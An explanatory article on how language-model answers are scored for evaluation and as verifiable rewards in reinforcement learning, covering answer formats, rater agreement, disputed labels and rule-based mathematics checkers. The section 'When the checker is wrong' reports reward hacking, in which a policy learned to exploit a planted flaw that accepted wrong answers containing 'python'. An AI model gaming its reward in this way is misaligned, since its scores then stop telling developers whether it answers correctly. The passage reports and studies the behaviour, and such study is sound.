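# Closed and open, objective and subjective: how model answers are scored, and which scores can serve as verifiable rewards

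## The two distinctions, and what a verifiable reward is

Developers score a language model's answers to evaluate the model or to train it. In an evaluation, the scores measure how good the model is. In reinforcement learning, they serve as rewards, and training makes the model more likely to produce whatever scored highly. Both uses need a checker that turns an answer into a number. The checker can be a fixed rule, a test run of the answer, or a second language model that acts as judge. Which checker is suitable depends mostly on whether the answer comes from a fixed list and whether competent people would agree about what is right.

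One training set can need several checkers. *Video-FLAIR* (Kulkarni and Fazli, 2026) trained a model to answer questions about images and videos. Each training question is labeled with its answer type, which determines the scoring rule.

| Answer type | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of an option | 1 if it equals the stored letter, otherwise 0 | B instead of C: 0 |
| Number | 1 / (1 + error²) | off by 1: 0.5; off by 3: 0.1 |
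| Moment in a video | falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over 5 seconds of error | off by 2 seconds: 0.6 |
| Time span in a video | overlap of the two spans divided by their union (temporal IoU) | no overlap: 0 |
| Box around an object | area of overlap divided by area of union | identical boxes: 1 |
| Text read from the picture, free answer or caption | ROUGE-L, the overlap in word sequence with a reference answer | two of three words shared, in order: 0.67 |

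Once the program has found the letter, the letter rule leaves little room for dispute, but the other rules depend on design choices. The number rule ignores scale, so an answer of 0.2 scores 0.99 when the correct answer is 0.1, while 1,010 scores about 0.01 when the correct answer is 1,000. Text overlap has a worse problem, because it can give a right answer and a wrong one the same score. If the question is what a child is holding and the reference answer is "a small cookie", then "a small biscuit" and "a small candle" both score 0.67, since each shares two of its three words with the reference. Kulkarni and Fazli chose ROUGE-L because the matching benchmarks use it, which keeps training consistent with testing but doesn't fix this problem. In their full reward, this answer score has the largest weight of seven terms, and the others cover such things as format and length.

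### Two independent distinctions

A closed answer is one the model picks from a set fixed in advance, such as the letters A to D. An open answer is one the model composes itself, so many wordings or solutions are possible. A question is objective if competent, informed people would agree on what counts as right, and subjective if they may disagree without any of them being mistaken. The first distinction concerns the form of the answer and the second concerns what is being asked, and every combination occurs.

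| | Objective question | Subjective question |
|---|---|---|
| Closed answer | According to the Law of Effect, do behaviors with negative consequences become more or less frequent? (four options) | Do bananas or apples taste better? |
| Open answer | Name three cities in Europe. | Write a story. |

The psychology question comes from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark of examination questions. The fruit and story examples come from *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (Yang, Tsai and Yamada, 2024), which treats the two distinctions as separate attributes of a dataset. A program with an answer key could score the fruit question instantly, but the key would record somebody's taste.

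The cities question, an example in *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026), has very many acceptable answers and leaves almost no room for opinion. If the stored reference is "Paris, Rome, Madrid", then "Oslo, Vienna, Lisbon" is just as good, though it shares no words with the reference. In the paper, such a response is "alternative-correct", while an "equivalent" response restates the reference in other words. Nearly everyone would also agree that a list containing a city outside Europe is wrong. But people could disagree about a city like Istanbul, which lies on two continents, so "objective" is better understood as a matter of degree.

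Yang and his co-authors draw the lines a little differently. They call a question closed-ended if it has finitely many correct answers, so they count trivia questions with short answers as closed. Those questions are open by the definition above, because the model has to produce the answer and can write it in more than one way. They call a question objective if the correctness of its answer does not depend on context, though for some multiple-choice datasets, including one on social common sense, they qualify this label as "plausible" instead of "factual". They label all ten datasets in their experiments closed and objective, and they limited themselves to such datasets because correctness was easier to determine.

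Whoever writes the test decides whether the answer is closed or open, and the decision changes the result. *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a benchmark of audio comprehension, poses the same items in both formats, with options and as a free response that a rubric scores from 0 to 1. It counts a free response as passing at 0.8 or above and as failing at 0.2 or below, and sets aside the scores in between, about 39% of the pairs of item and model. In 21% of all pairs the model succeeded in both formats, and in 15% it failed in both. In 19% it was right only when it had options, because recognizing an answer is often easier than producing it. In the remaining 6% it was right only without options, which can happen when a wrong option is distracting. On one item, all five models gave the right answer freely, but four of them picked a more dramatic wrong option when they saw the list.

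Many questions fall between the letter and the story, with one right answer that can be written in several ways. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, call these "semi-open". Their example comes from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems: 50 fairies fly over a forest, half as many join them, 30 leave, and 45 remain. A model may write "45", "45.0" or "forty-five fairies", and a sensible checker accepts all three. *xVerify* (2025), which presents a model trained to verify answers, gives its annotators the same rule: "12000" and "12,000" are equivalent, though names, places and dates must match the reference strictly.

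Semi-open answers are a kind of open answer, since the model composes them, but the checker only has to recognize one value written in different ways. Li and his co-authors also put short programs in this category, though they fit it less well. Two programs that pass the same tests may use quite different methods, and reformatting won't make them identical. Differences in how an answer is written can also complicate the checking of closed answers. A model that replies in sentences may give the option's letter, its text, or a letter and a text that contradict each other. In the last case, the text takes precedence under the *xVerify* criteria.

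### What examiners mean by "objective"

Examiners use "objective" in another sense, for a question that a clerk or a machine can mark without judgement, whatever the subject. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models on GAOKAO Benchmark* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the word this way. It sorts 2,811 questions from the Chinese university entrance examination of 2010 to 2022 by whether a human has to mark the answer. The 1,781 objective questions are all multiple-choice. The 1,030 subjective ones consist of 786 open-ended questions, 218 gap-filling items and 26 correction exercises. Mathematics questions appear in both groups, so "subjective" here does not mean that the answer is a matter of taste. On the science stream's mathematics papers, one version of GPT-4 earned 54.5% of the marks on the objective questions and 24.6% on the subjective ones, where the two teachers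 who marked each answer also assessed the reasoning.

People have worried about judgement in marking for more than a century. In 1912 Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent the same two English papers to 200 teachers. Brimi (2011) recounts in *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English* that marks for a single paper could differ by 35 or 40 points out of 100 in the 142 replies they evaluated. Twenty-two teachers failed a paper that the pupil's own teacher had passed. Starch and Elliott wrote that a pupil's promotion depends to a considerable extent on "the subjective estimate of his teacher". Brimi repeated the exercise with teachers from one school district, all trained in the same scheme for assessing writing. The 73 who marked out of 100 gave one essay scores from 50 to 96. The essay argued against abortion, and Brimi concedes that the markers' own views may have widened the range.

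Meadows and Billington relate that in 1913 Starch and Elliott turned to mathematics, where they expected closer agreement than on English essays, but the marks varied even more widely. Some teachers had taken account of a script's poor appearance and others had ignored it. Teachers disagreed about the marks for one item roughly as much as about the whole paper, according to *What We Know About Grading*. After a third study, in history, Starch and Elliott attributed the variation to "the examiner and method of examination" rather than to the subject.

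The mathematics teachers presumably agreed on which results were correct, but they differed over how many points an untidy or half-finished solution deserved. Marking can therefore need judgement even when everyone agrees on what is right. The fruit question, by contrast, has no right answer, yet marking it with a key needs no judgement. Zhang and colleagues provide a modern hint of this difference within their "subjective" class. When GPT-4-turbo marked the answers using detailed criteria from teachers, its totals differed from the human totals by no more than 2% of full marks in the science stream and by around 5% in the humanities. They attribute this to more explicit answers and criteria in the sciences.

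### Raw agreement and kappa

To find out how far people agree, researchers give the same answers to two or more raters. Raw agreement is the share of answers on which the verdicts coincide. It flatters raters who pass nearly everything, since two such raters will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa removes the share that luck would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

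Suppose two raters judge the same 100 answers and each passes 80. They agree on 90 answers, passing 75 and failing 15, and disagree on the other 10. If each rater had independently passed 80% of the answers at random, both would pass an answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both would fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69.

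The same 90% agreement is hard to interpret without the raters' pass rates. If each rater passes half of the answers, chance agreement falls to 0.5 and kappa rises to 0.8. If each passes 95%, chance agreement is 0.905 and kappa drops slightly below zero, which means that the raters agreed no more often than they would by chance.

Neither figure is enough to determine whether a question is objective. Raters who share a misconception can agree perfectly, and the 1913 marks show that raters with loose instructions can disagree widely even on a subject with definite answers. Low agreement is evidence that a question is subjective only if competent raters still disagree when they have clear criteria and enough time.

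### Learning from a check

The usual way to train chat models on human judgement has been reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as rewards. *Tulu 3* (2024), the published recipe for a family of open models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, for a simpler method that replaces the reward model with a verification function. The function gives 10 points if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. A separate penalty grows as the model in training, called the policy, moves further from its starting version.

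The Tulu team used 29,946 prompts. Half were mathematics problems, 7,473 from GSM8K and 7,500 from the harder MATH, and a program extracted the final answer to each and compared it with the stored one. The other 14,973 were instructions with a constraint that a program can test, such as a minimum length. A verifiable reward therefore need not cover the whole answer. If a prompt asks for a story of at least 300 words, a program can count the words but can't judge the quality of the story.

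The gains were modest and mostly on the tasks the team had targeted. The 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score rose from 84.3 to 87.6 and its MATH score from 42.0 to 43.7, while its average over all benchmarks rose from 64.4 to 64.8. Adding the reward model's scores to the verified ones made the results noisier.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, places this stage among the precursors of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's developers gave the method a far larger role. They trained a first version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked solutions. The model had to put its final answer in a set place, and the accuracy reward depended on whether that answer matched the known result or, for programs, on whether the code passed test cases. A format reward of equal weight trained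 the model to mark off its reasoning from its answer. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The training loop has three steps. The policy writes several answers to the same question (16 in R1-Zero's case, 8 in Video-FLAIR's). The checker scores each of them. An update then makes the better answers more probable and the worse ones less so. "Better" here means better than the rest of the group, and the group-relative advantage expresses it:

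advantage = (reward of this answer − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that 2 of 8 answers are right and receive a reward of 1, while the other 6 receive 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the two right answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely, pushing each wrong answer a third as strongly as each right one. A right answer's advantage is larger when fewer answers are right. If only one of the eight were right, its advantage would be +2.65.

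If all 8 answers score alike, whether all are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, all advantages are zero, and the policy learns nothing about correctness from that question. Questions that are too easy or too hard for the current policy therefore waste computation. Kulkarni and Fazli removed them beforehand. They let the model try each candidate question four times and kept only those it got right exactly twice, which left about 9,000.

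When a rule gives partial credit, dividing by the standard deviation can make a small difference in score affect the policy as strongly as the difference between right and wrong. If four answers score 0.50 and four score 0.52, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if four had scored 0 and four had scored 1. If the score measures text overlap, that difference of 0.02 may come from a single filler word.

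### When the checker is wrong

A reward is called verifiable if a check can compute it, though authors differ on which checks qualify, and the check can still be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, defines the false positive rate as the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and the false negative rate as the share of right answers that it rejects. On hard questions, where most answers are wrong, even a low false positive rate can mean that a large share of the rewards go to wrong answers. For example, if 20 of 100 answers are right and both rates are 10%, the checker accepts 18 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so almost a third of the rewards go to wrong answers.

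One checker error changes the advantage of every answer in the group. In the example with 2 right answers out of 8, if the checker also accepts one wrong answer, that answer gets the same advantage as the two right ones, +1.29. If the checker instead rejects one of the two right answers, that answer gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong ones, and the update makes it less likely.

Random scoring errors do limited harm if they are not too frequent. They shrink the average gap in reward between a right answer and a wrong one from 1 to J, where J is 1 minus the false positive rate minus the false negative rate. If both rates are 10%, J is 0.8, and the main effect should be slower learning. If J is zero, the reward doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and if J is negative, it favors wrong ones. This account is simplified, and Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which some models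 collapsed at noise levels that others tolerated.

Systematic errors are more dangerous, because they depend on something in the answer that the policy can learn to supply. Raising the score this way, without answering better, is called reward hacking. Gupta and Joshi describe controlled arithmetic tasks in which the experimenters planted such a flaw in the checker. When the checker accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", the share of problems solved at the first attempt ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean checker. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half of the time. For exploitation to develop, the policy must sometimes produce the trigger by chance, and the trigger must earn more reward than honest attempts do.

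DeepSeek-R1's developers did not use learned reward models for mathematics, code or logic because they had seen reward hacking with such models in large-scale training. For general requests, they used one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety to capture human preferences. In the final stage of reinforcement learning, they used those rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because they had found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

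## Choosing from a list: exam questions and disputed labels

The same checker can score a four-option exam question and a question such as "Is this reply ironic, yes or no?" by testing whether the answer exactly matches a stored option. For the exam question, the stored option is one that competent people would accept as correct. For the irony question, it is usually the option that most of a small group of raters chose.

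Both kinds of question can occur in one benchmark. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez et al., 2026) contains multiple-choice questions about 12-second clips of young children interacting with others. People chose the option marked correct 95.3% of the time when asked what happened at a given moment, but only 67.8% of the time when asked what the main activity was. Qwen3.5-27B, the best open model, showed the reverse pattern, with 67.3% and 83.4%. It probably did not understand the activities better than people did. Several things in a clip can count as the main activity, and the model's choices may have matched the annotators' convention more often. The wrong options may also have helped it, since a related Qwen model wrote them.

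### From the letter to the score

The prompt usually tells the model to put its letter in a set place, for example after the word "Answer". A program reads the letter there and compares it with the stored answer. If the program finds no letter, or mistakes the first word of "A closer look shows..." for a choice, a right answer can score 0. Otherwise the comparison hardly ever fails. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) divides the errors in verifiable rewards into wrong stored answers and faulty comparisons. When the answer is a letter, most of the risk comes from wrong stored answers.

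A model can also pick the right letter by luck. If it picks at random among k options, it scores 1/k on average. If it answers a share s of the questions correctly without guessing and picks at random on the rest, its expected score is s + (1 − s)/k. A model with s = 60% therefore scores about 70% with four options and about 61.5% with 26.

*AgentVidBench* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) asks 100 questions about 71 videos. Each question has 26 options, labeled A to Z, to reduce the expected score from guessing to 3.85%. If the answer is a number, the wrong options are nearby integers. Otherwise they are similar words or other things visible in the video. Some lists include a statement that the video doesn't contain the answer, and sometimes that option is correct.

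A longer list of options doesn't correct a wrong answer key. One of the five authors wrote each question, and two others answered it without seeing the key. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.826 across the three answers. Despite this high agreement, the review flagged 22 of the 100 questions. The authors corrected seven keys, replaced one question and reworded 23. With the original keys, a model that answered everything correctly would have lost about seven points, and training would have rewarded a wrong letter on seven questions. Outsiders might have found more errors, since all the reviewers were benchmark authors. Still, the reviewers could settle a dispute by rewatching the video, as one would expect with objective questions.

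Another way to discourage guessing is to give credit only for a complete set of answers. *TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) pairs videos that look alike but differ in what happens over time, such as a person shaking a cup and a person holding it still. It asks the same two questions about both videos, and the right answer to each question is different for each video. Every question has two options, so random guessing gets half of them right on average but gets all four right only 6.3% of the time. A model that ignored the videos and always gave the same answer to the same question would also get half right, but it would never complete a set. When credit required all four answers, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 76.2% to 48.2%, while the human score fell only from 99.3% to 98.2%.

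### What the options give away

The 1/k figure holds only if the options contain no clues to the answer, but they often do. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 83% on a two-option version of TruthfulQA. On MMLU-Pro, a successor to MMLU for which GPT-4 Turbo wrote additional wrong options, it scored 41%, where chance is 10%. Going from four options to ten thus lowered the chance rate but not the trained model's score. As Chandak and colleagues note, a model that can see the question doesn't necessarily use these clues, so the scores show how much the options reveal, not how much models exploit them.

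Chandak and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-7B answer the hardest problems in MATH twice, once with options and once without, and used a rule-based program to check the free answers. Scott's π, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, was only 0.26 between the two sets of right-or-wrong grades. In 85% of the mismatches, the model chose the right option but failed to produce the right answer without the options.

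They then tried a format in which the model judges each option separately and must accept only the right one. The average score was close to that of the free answers, about 50% against 52%, but the two methods often passed different problems, so π was still only 0.43. An evaluation may need only the average, but a reward applies to each answer, so errors that cancel out in the average can still misdirect training.

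### A lucky guess as a reward

In training, a lucky guess is a false positive for knowledge. The program compares the letters correctly, but the update reinforces reasoning that did not lead to the answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out that a 0/1 reward is the same for a confident correct answer and a lucky guess, and the same for a wrong answer and declining to answer. A policy that maximizes this reward should therefore always guess.

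A policy that knows nothing about a four-option question and guesses eight times will be right twice on average. When exactly two guesses are right, each gets an advantage of +1.73, whatever reasoning came before it. All eight guesses score the same about 10% of the time, so roughly 90% of groups produce an update. With 26 options, about 27% of groups do. If the policy had to work out a number instead of choosing from a list, it would usually be wrong all eight times, and there would then be no update.

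Choosing questions of medium difficulty removes only some of this noise. Kulkarni and Fazli's filter keeps questions answered correctly in exactly two of four tries, and a model guessing at random would meet that condition on about 21% of four-option questions. Repeated training on such a question makes the letter in the answer key more likely, since no other letter earns a reward, but the policy may be memorizing that letter without learning anything about the subject.

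Damani and colleagues addressed guessing by having the model state its confidence, q, with each answer. The reward is the usual 1 or 0 for correctness, minus the squared difference between q and that 1 or 0. This squared difference is the Brier score, long used in weather forecasting. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that the expected reward is 2pq − q² if an answer is right with probability p. This is highest when q equals p. A model guessing among four options can expect about 0.06 if it states 25% confidence and −0.5 if it states 100%. When q equals p, the expected reward is p², so answers that are more likely to be right still earn more.

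They tested this on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. The answers are short texts, but the same reasoning about guesses applies. With the plain 0/1 reward, the model's stated confidence differed from its share of right answers by 37 percentage points on average. With the added term, the difference was 3 points, and accuracy hardly changed (from 63.0% to 62.1%).

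### When the key is a vote

Careful review can correct the key to an exam question, but it may never settle a disputed label. Some researchers therefore publish every rater's vote. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, ran the third edition of a competition called Learning with Disagreements, using four datasets of this kind. These are examples from each:

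| Question | Votes |
|---|---|
| Is "It's ok, wine has fixed everything" an ironic reply to "Oh dear"? | yes, yes, yes |
| Does "yeah i can believe that" imply "I agree with what you said"? | 2 for "yes", 2 for "neither implied nor contradicted" |
| How sarcastic is it to answer Steve's "hi!" with "hi"? (1 to 6) | 1, 1, 2, 3 |
| Do "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" mean the same? (−5 to 5) | −3, −1, 4, 5 |

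The four raters split on the alien questions, and their mean vote of 1.25 matches none of their votes. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that repeated ratings often fall into clusters or at opposite extremes rather than close to a mean, especially when the attribute is subjective.

Four votes are too few to show whether a split is stable. ChaosNLI, a dataset on natural language inference, has 100 votes per item. In most of it, raters decide whether a text makes a statement true, false, or neither. For two of its three parts, according to *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020), the researchers picked items on which only three of the five original raters had agreed. ChaosNLI therefore can't show how common disagreement is in general. But in one of those two parts, readers disagreed even though the writer of each statement had one label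 in mind. According to *SHALA-LLM* (2026), the writers had composed each statement to be definitely true, possibly true or definitely false given a photo caption.

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States judge the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. Aroyo and colleagues discarded 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving the same label throughout, which left 104 votes per conversation. Latine raters agreed most with one another when measured by inter-rater reliability, but white raters did when measured by the share who chose the most popular answer.

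Most annotation projects have only three to five raters per conversation, which is too few for close cases. Suppose that 60% of all potential raters would call a conversation offensive. Most of a random panel of five would still choose "not offensive" about 32% of the time. With 101 raters, that would happen about 2% of the time. An answer key based on a small panel can therefore be wrong even about what the majority thinks.

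Some disagreement also comes from errors. For VariErr, another dataset in the competition, four annotators labeled 500 items and explained their choices. They then judged whether each label was valid given its explanation. This second round helps separate careless labels from minority readings that other annotators find reasonable.

### Exact match on a 60/40 split

Suppose that 60 of 100 raters call a post offensive and 40 do not. Let p be the probability that the policy gives to "offensive", and let each answer earn 1 if it matches the vote of a randomly drawn rater and 0 otherwise. Then:

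expected reward = 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

The expected reward rises linearly with p, so the best policy always answers "offensive" and gets 0.60 on average. A policy that answered "offensive" 60% of the time, in proportion to the votes, would get only 0.52. If the dataset stores the majority label as a fixed key, the expected reward is p, and the best policy is the same whether the votes split 51 to 49 or 99 to 1. *SanSi* (2026), which presents a model for choosing among options, notes that a 0/1 reward trains the answer without training the probability.

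A squared-error score has a different optimum. Let the model report p as a number, and let the penalty be the squared distance between p and the drawn vote, which counts as 1 for "offensive" and 0 for "not offensive":

expected penalty = 0.6(1 − p)² + 0.4p² = (p − 0.6)² + 0.24

The penalty is smallest when the model reports exactly 60%.

| Probability given to "offensive" | Expected reward, exact match | Expected penalty, squared error |
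|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

*SanSi* and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) both describe a way to achieve the same thing with the 0/1 reward, by subtracting the model's own probability for the chosen option. Suppose "offensive" earns the 0/1 reward 60% of the time, but the model gives it a probability of 0.9. Choosing it then earns 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 on average, and choosing the other option earns 0.4 − 0.1 = +0.3. Training therefore lowers the 0.9 until it reaches 0.6, where both choices earn zero on average. *Narrow Decision Models* adds that developers who already have the labels can train on the squared error directly and avoid the noise of sampling. Both methods need the probability of an option, which is easy to read off when there are only a few options. Damani and colleagues note that listing and scoring every possible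 answer is generally impractical when answers are open.

Under squared error, the best report is 60% only if the dataset keeps the individual votes. If it stores just the majority label, "offensive" is right every time and the best report is 100%. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) makes this point with a 60/40 split. A model that predicts the majority label with full confidence has no calibration error, yet it misses the 40% who disagree. Being well calibrated about one's own answer is therefore a separate ability from estimating how people divide.

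### Do reasoning models predict disagreement worse?

The derivation applies to a policy trained on disputed labels. RLVR mostly uses mathematics and code, so only experiments can show whether it makes a model worse at recognizing disagreement in other tasks.

Ni and colleagues compared five reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models derived from it, with chat models built on the same base models. Each model read the raters' original instructions and estimated what share of the raters would give a certain label. The five datasets covered hate speech, three kinds of emotion and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. Testing five model sizes on each dataset, with and without examples in the prompt, gave 50 comparisons. The reasoning models came closer to the real split than the chat models in 62% of the comparisons on randomly chosen items, many of which caused little disagreement, but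 in only 18% on items where the minority held between a third and a half of the votes.

The differences were moderate, and reasoning itself did not seem to cause them. On the disputed chatbot answers, with no examples in the prompt, the reasoning models missed the real share by an average of 24 percentage points. Chat models missed it by 20 points when they reasoned step by step first and by 27 when they answered immediately. The order was the same in four of the five datasets. Ni and colleagues also read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart gave different estimates. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the instructions and assumed everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model considered people's different backgrounds.

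This is weak evidence about the reward itself. The four smaller reasoning models learned by imitating R1's outputs and did not go through its reinforcement learning. R1's own training also included rewards based on human preferences. A cleaner test would be to train two copies of one model, one with verifiable rewards and one without, and compare their estimates.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) reached a more favorable result in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They measured the probabilities that seven open reasoning models gave to the options in ChaosNLI, before and after each model reasoned. In 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset part, reasoning brought the probabilities closer to the human votes. This could happen even when accuracy fell, as it did for five of the seven models on one part of the dataset.

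They then gave one model's written reasoning to another. On that same part, the reasoning text accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy. It accounted for only 8.7% of the variation in distance from the human votes, while the model reading the text accounted for 83.3%. The reasoning largely determined which option ranked first, but the probabilities of the other options depended mainly on the model. The two studies are compatible because Ni and colleagues compared differently trained models, while Chen and colleagues compared the same model at two moments. The studies also obtained the probabilities differently, with Ni and colleagues asking for a number and Chen and colleagues reading it from the model's output probabilities.

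The length of a model's reasoning may indicate how much people disagree about an item. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 reasoned longer about items on which people's estimates varied more, with a rank correlation of 0.50. However, the pooled estimates of all the tested models resembled the human estimates less than people's estimates resembled each other.

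Models also converge when they give advice. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, gave 25 models 2,262 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions and votes from ten people. Where people were evenly divided, a model's repeated answers still agreed more than 91% of the time on average. Single answers from ten models of different families agreed more than 83% of the time, so switching to another assistant would seldom change the recommendation. The prompts told the models to commit to one action, which ruled out "it depends". Training toward a single label would produce such uniformity, but the experiment did not test the cause. Some frontier models went against a strong human consensus in 15–20% of cases.

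### One label or all the votes

A single label is useful because someone often has to act on it. A moderator must remove a post or leave it up, and users want similar posts to receive similar treatment. A written policy can also make the question more objective. Raters may disagree about whether a post is offensive but agree about whether it contains a word from a list. Exact match is so simple and takes so little compute that some developers even turn writing tasks into multiple-choice questions.

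Reducing the votes to a label loses information. With the votes, a platform can send a 51/49 case to a human and handle a 99/1 case automatically. It can also hide anything that at least 30% of raters find unsafe, and choose a lower threshold for a children's service, without collecting new ratings. Taubenfeld and colleagues worry that a model which takes the same side of a divided question with millions of users pushes them all in one direction. They leave the ideal behavior open and do not conclude that an assistant should pick its advice at random in proportion to the votes.

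The main objections to keeping the votes are that they are expensive to collect and hard to predict. Leonardelli and colleagues scored systems on how far their predicted distribution of votes was from the real one and, separately, on how well they predicted each rater's own vote. A baseline that ignored the item and always gave the most common distribution came eighth of 15 entries on the first score. A similar baseline for individual votes came fifth of 11 on the second. The three best systems first predicted each rater's vote and then added up the votes. They could learn each rater's habits because every rater in the test also appeared in the training data, so their results may not carry over to new raters.

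Real votes can still be worth the expense. On the disputed chatbot answers in Ni and colleagues' study, a small model trained on thousands of human ratings missed the real share by 9 percentage points, against 18 for the best prompted large model. On the disputed hate-speech posts, the small model did worse, missing by 25 points against 17 for the best large one.

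## The final answer to a mathematics problem, checked by rules

People who solve a mathematics problem correctly get the same answer, so scoring it doesn't require votes. But the model writes its own answer, and it can write one half as 1/2, 0.5, 50% or, if the question is about a length, 0.5 m. The checker has to determine whether the model's answer equals the stored answer, or key. Developers usually use fixed rules for this, because they are fast and need little compute. The rules sometimes accept wrong answers, but more often they reject right ones.

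### The steps of a rule-based checker

The program in ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils* is a simplified version of the evaluation code for Qwen2.5-Math, a family of mathematics models. It works in five steps:

1. **Find the final answer.** The program looks for the last "box" in the response, a command in LaTeX (the markup language for formulas) that draws a frame around an expression. If there is no box, it looks for a phrase such as "the answer is". If that fails too, it takes the last number in the text.
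2. **Normalize it.** The program deletes spaces, dollar signs, percent signs and a final period. It also deletes more than a hundred units and other words, from "kg" to "monkey", and turns 1/2 into a LaTeX fraction.
3. **Compare the texts.** If the normalized answer and the normalized key are identical, the answer scores 1.
4. **Compare the numbers.** If both are plain decimal numbers, the program accepts a difference of up to 0.01%. It also accepts the key multiplied or divided by 100, to allow for percentages. Any other number scores 0.
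5. **Compare symbolically.** If at least one of the two is not a plain number, the program compares intervals and matrices entry by entry. It passes other expressions to SymPy, an algebra program, which subtracts one from the other and checks whether the result is zero.

The same answer can pass or fail depending on how the key is written:

| Answer | After normalizing | If the key is 0.5 | If the key is 1/2 |
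|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | LaTeX fraction | accepted if SymPy can read the fraction | accepted |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | accepted | accepted if SymPy can read the fraction |
| 50% | 50 | accepted as 100 times the key | rejected |
| 0.5 m | 0.5 | accepted | accepted if SymPy can read the fraction |
| 0.5m | 0.5m | rejected | rejected |

The program allows for percentages only when it compares two decimal numbers, so 50% fails against a fraction. It recognizes a unit only if a space or symbol separates it from the number, so "0.5m" fails against both the fraction and the decimal key. The program also accepts some wrong answers because it deletes percent signs and units before comparing the numbers. It treats 50% and 50 as the same, and it accepts "50 m" when the key is "0.5 m". The key must be boxed too, because the same routine reads it. If the key were an unboxed 1/2, the program would take the last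 number, 2.

Symbolic comparison is useful for longer expressions. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) gives the example of 1/e² − 1/6, which equals (6 − e²)/(6e²). Cleaning the text cannot make these two expressions identical, but an algebra program can show that their difference is zero.

The reward function that PyTorch provides for the MATH problems compares answers symbolically only if the Math-Verify library is installed. Otherwise it strips surrounding spaces and compares the texts, so the same training script can reward different answers on two machines. Developers also copy checkers from one another, which can spread their flaws. The logic of a grader from inclusionAI is largely copied from the original MATH code, according to its header, which also credits four other projects.

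### An audit of four configurations

Counting a checker's false negatives normally requires someone to judge which rejected answers were right. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) avoided this by starting from the answer keys. A program rewrote each key in ways that could not change its value, such as adding a period or writing a fraction in unreduced form, so any rejection of these rewrites is a false negative. It also made rewrites that did change the value, such as adding one to a number, so any acceptance of these is a false positive.

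The audit used 4,990 answer keys. Most came from GSM8K, MATH and the larger Big-Math collection, but Xin wrote 2,000 because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the collected answers. The audit used 43 kinds of rewrite and four checker configurations, and produced 307,420 verdicts.

| Configuration | How it compares answers | Equivalent rewrites accepted |
|---|---|---|
| String normalizer from DeepSeek-Math | cleans both texts and compares them | 95.2% |
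| Three-step cascade | text, then numbers within 0.01%, then SymPy | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX (the default) | extracts a LaTeX formula and compares it symbolically | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions only | extracts an ordinary expression and compares it symbolically | 53.8% |

These percentages don't all cover the same rewrites, because Xin scored each configuration only on the notations within its stated scope. The string normalizer's scope excludes sets and unreduced fractions, for example, and it rejected all of them. If all 31,266 equivalent rewrites count for every configuration, the acceptance rates become about 87%, 87%, 80% and 42%, in the order of the table. The string normalizer then loses its lead, and the gap between the best and the worst grows slightly. The gap also remains when the 2,000 composed keys are left out, with rates from 57.5% to 88.3%.

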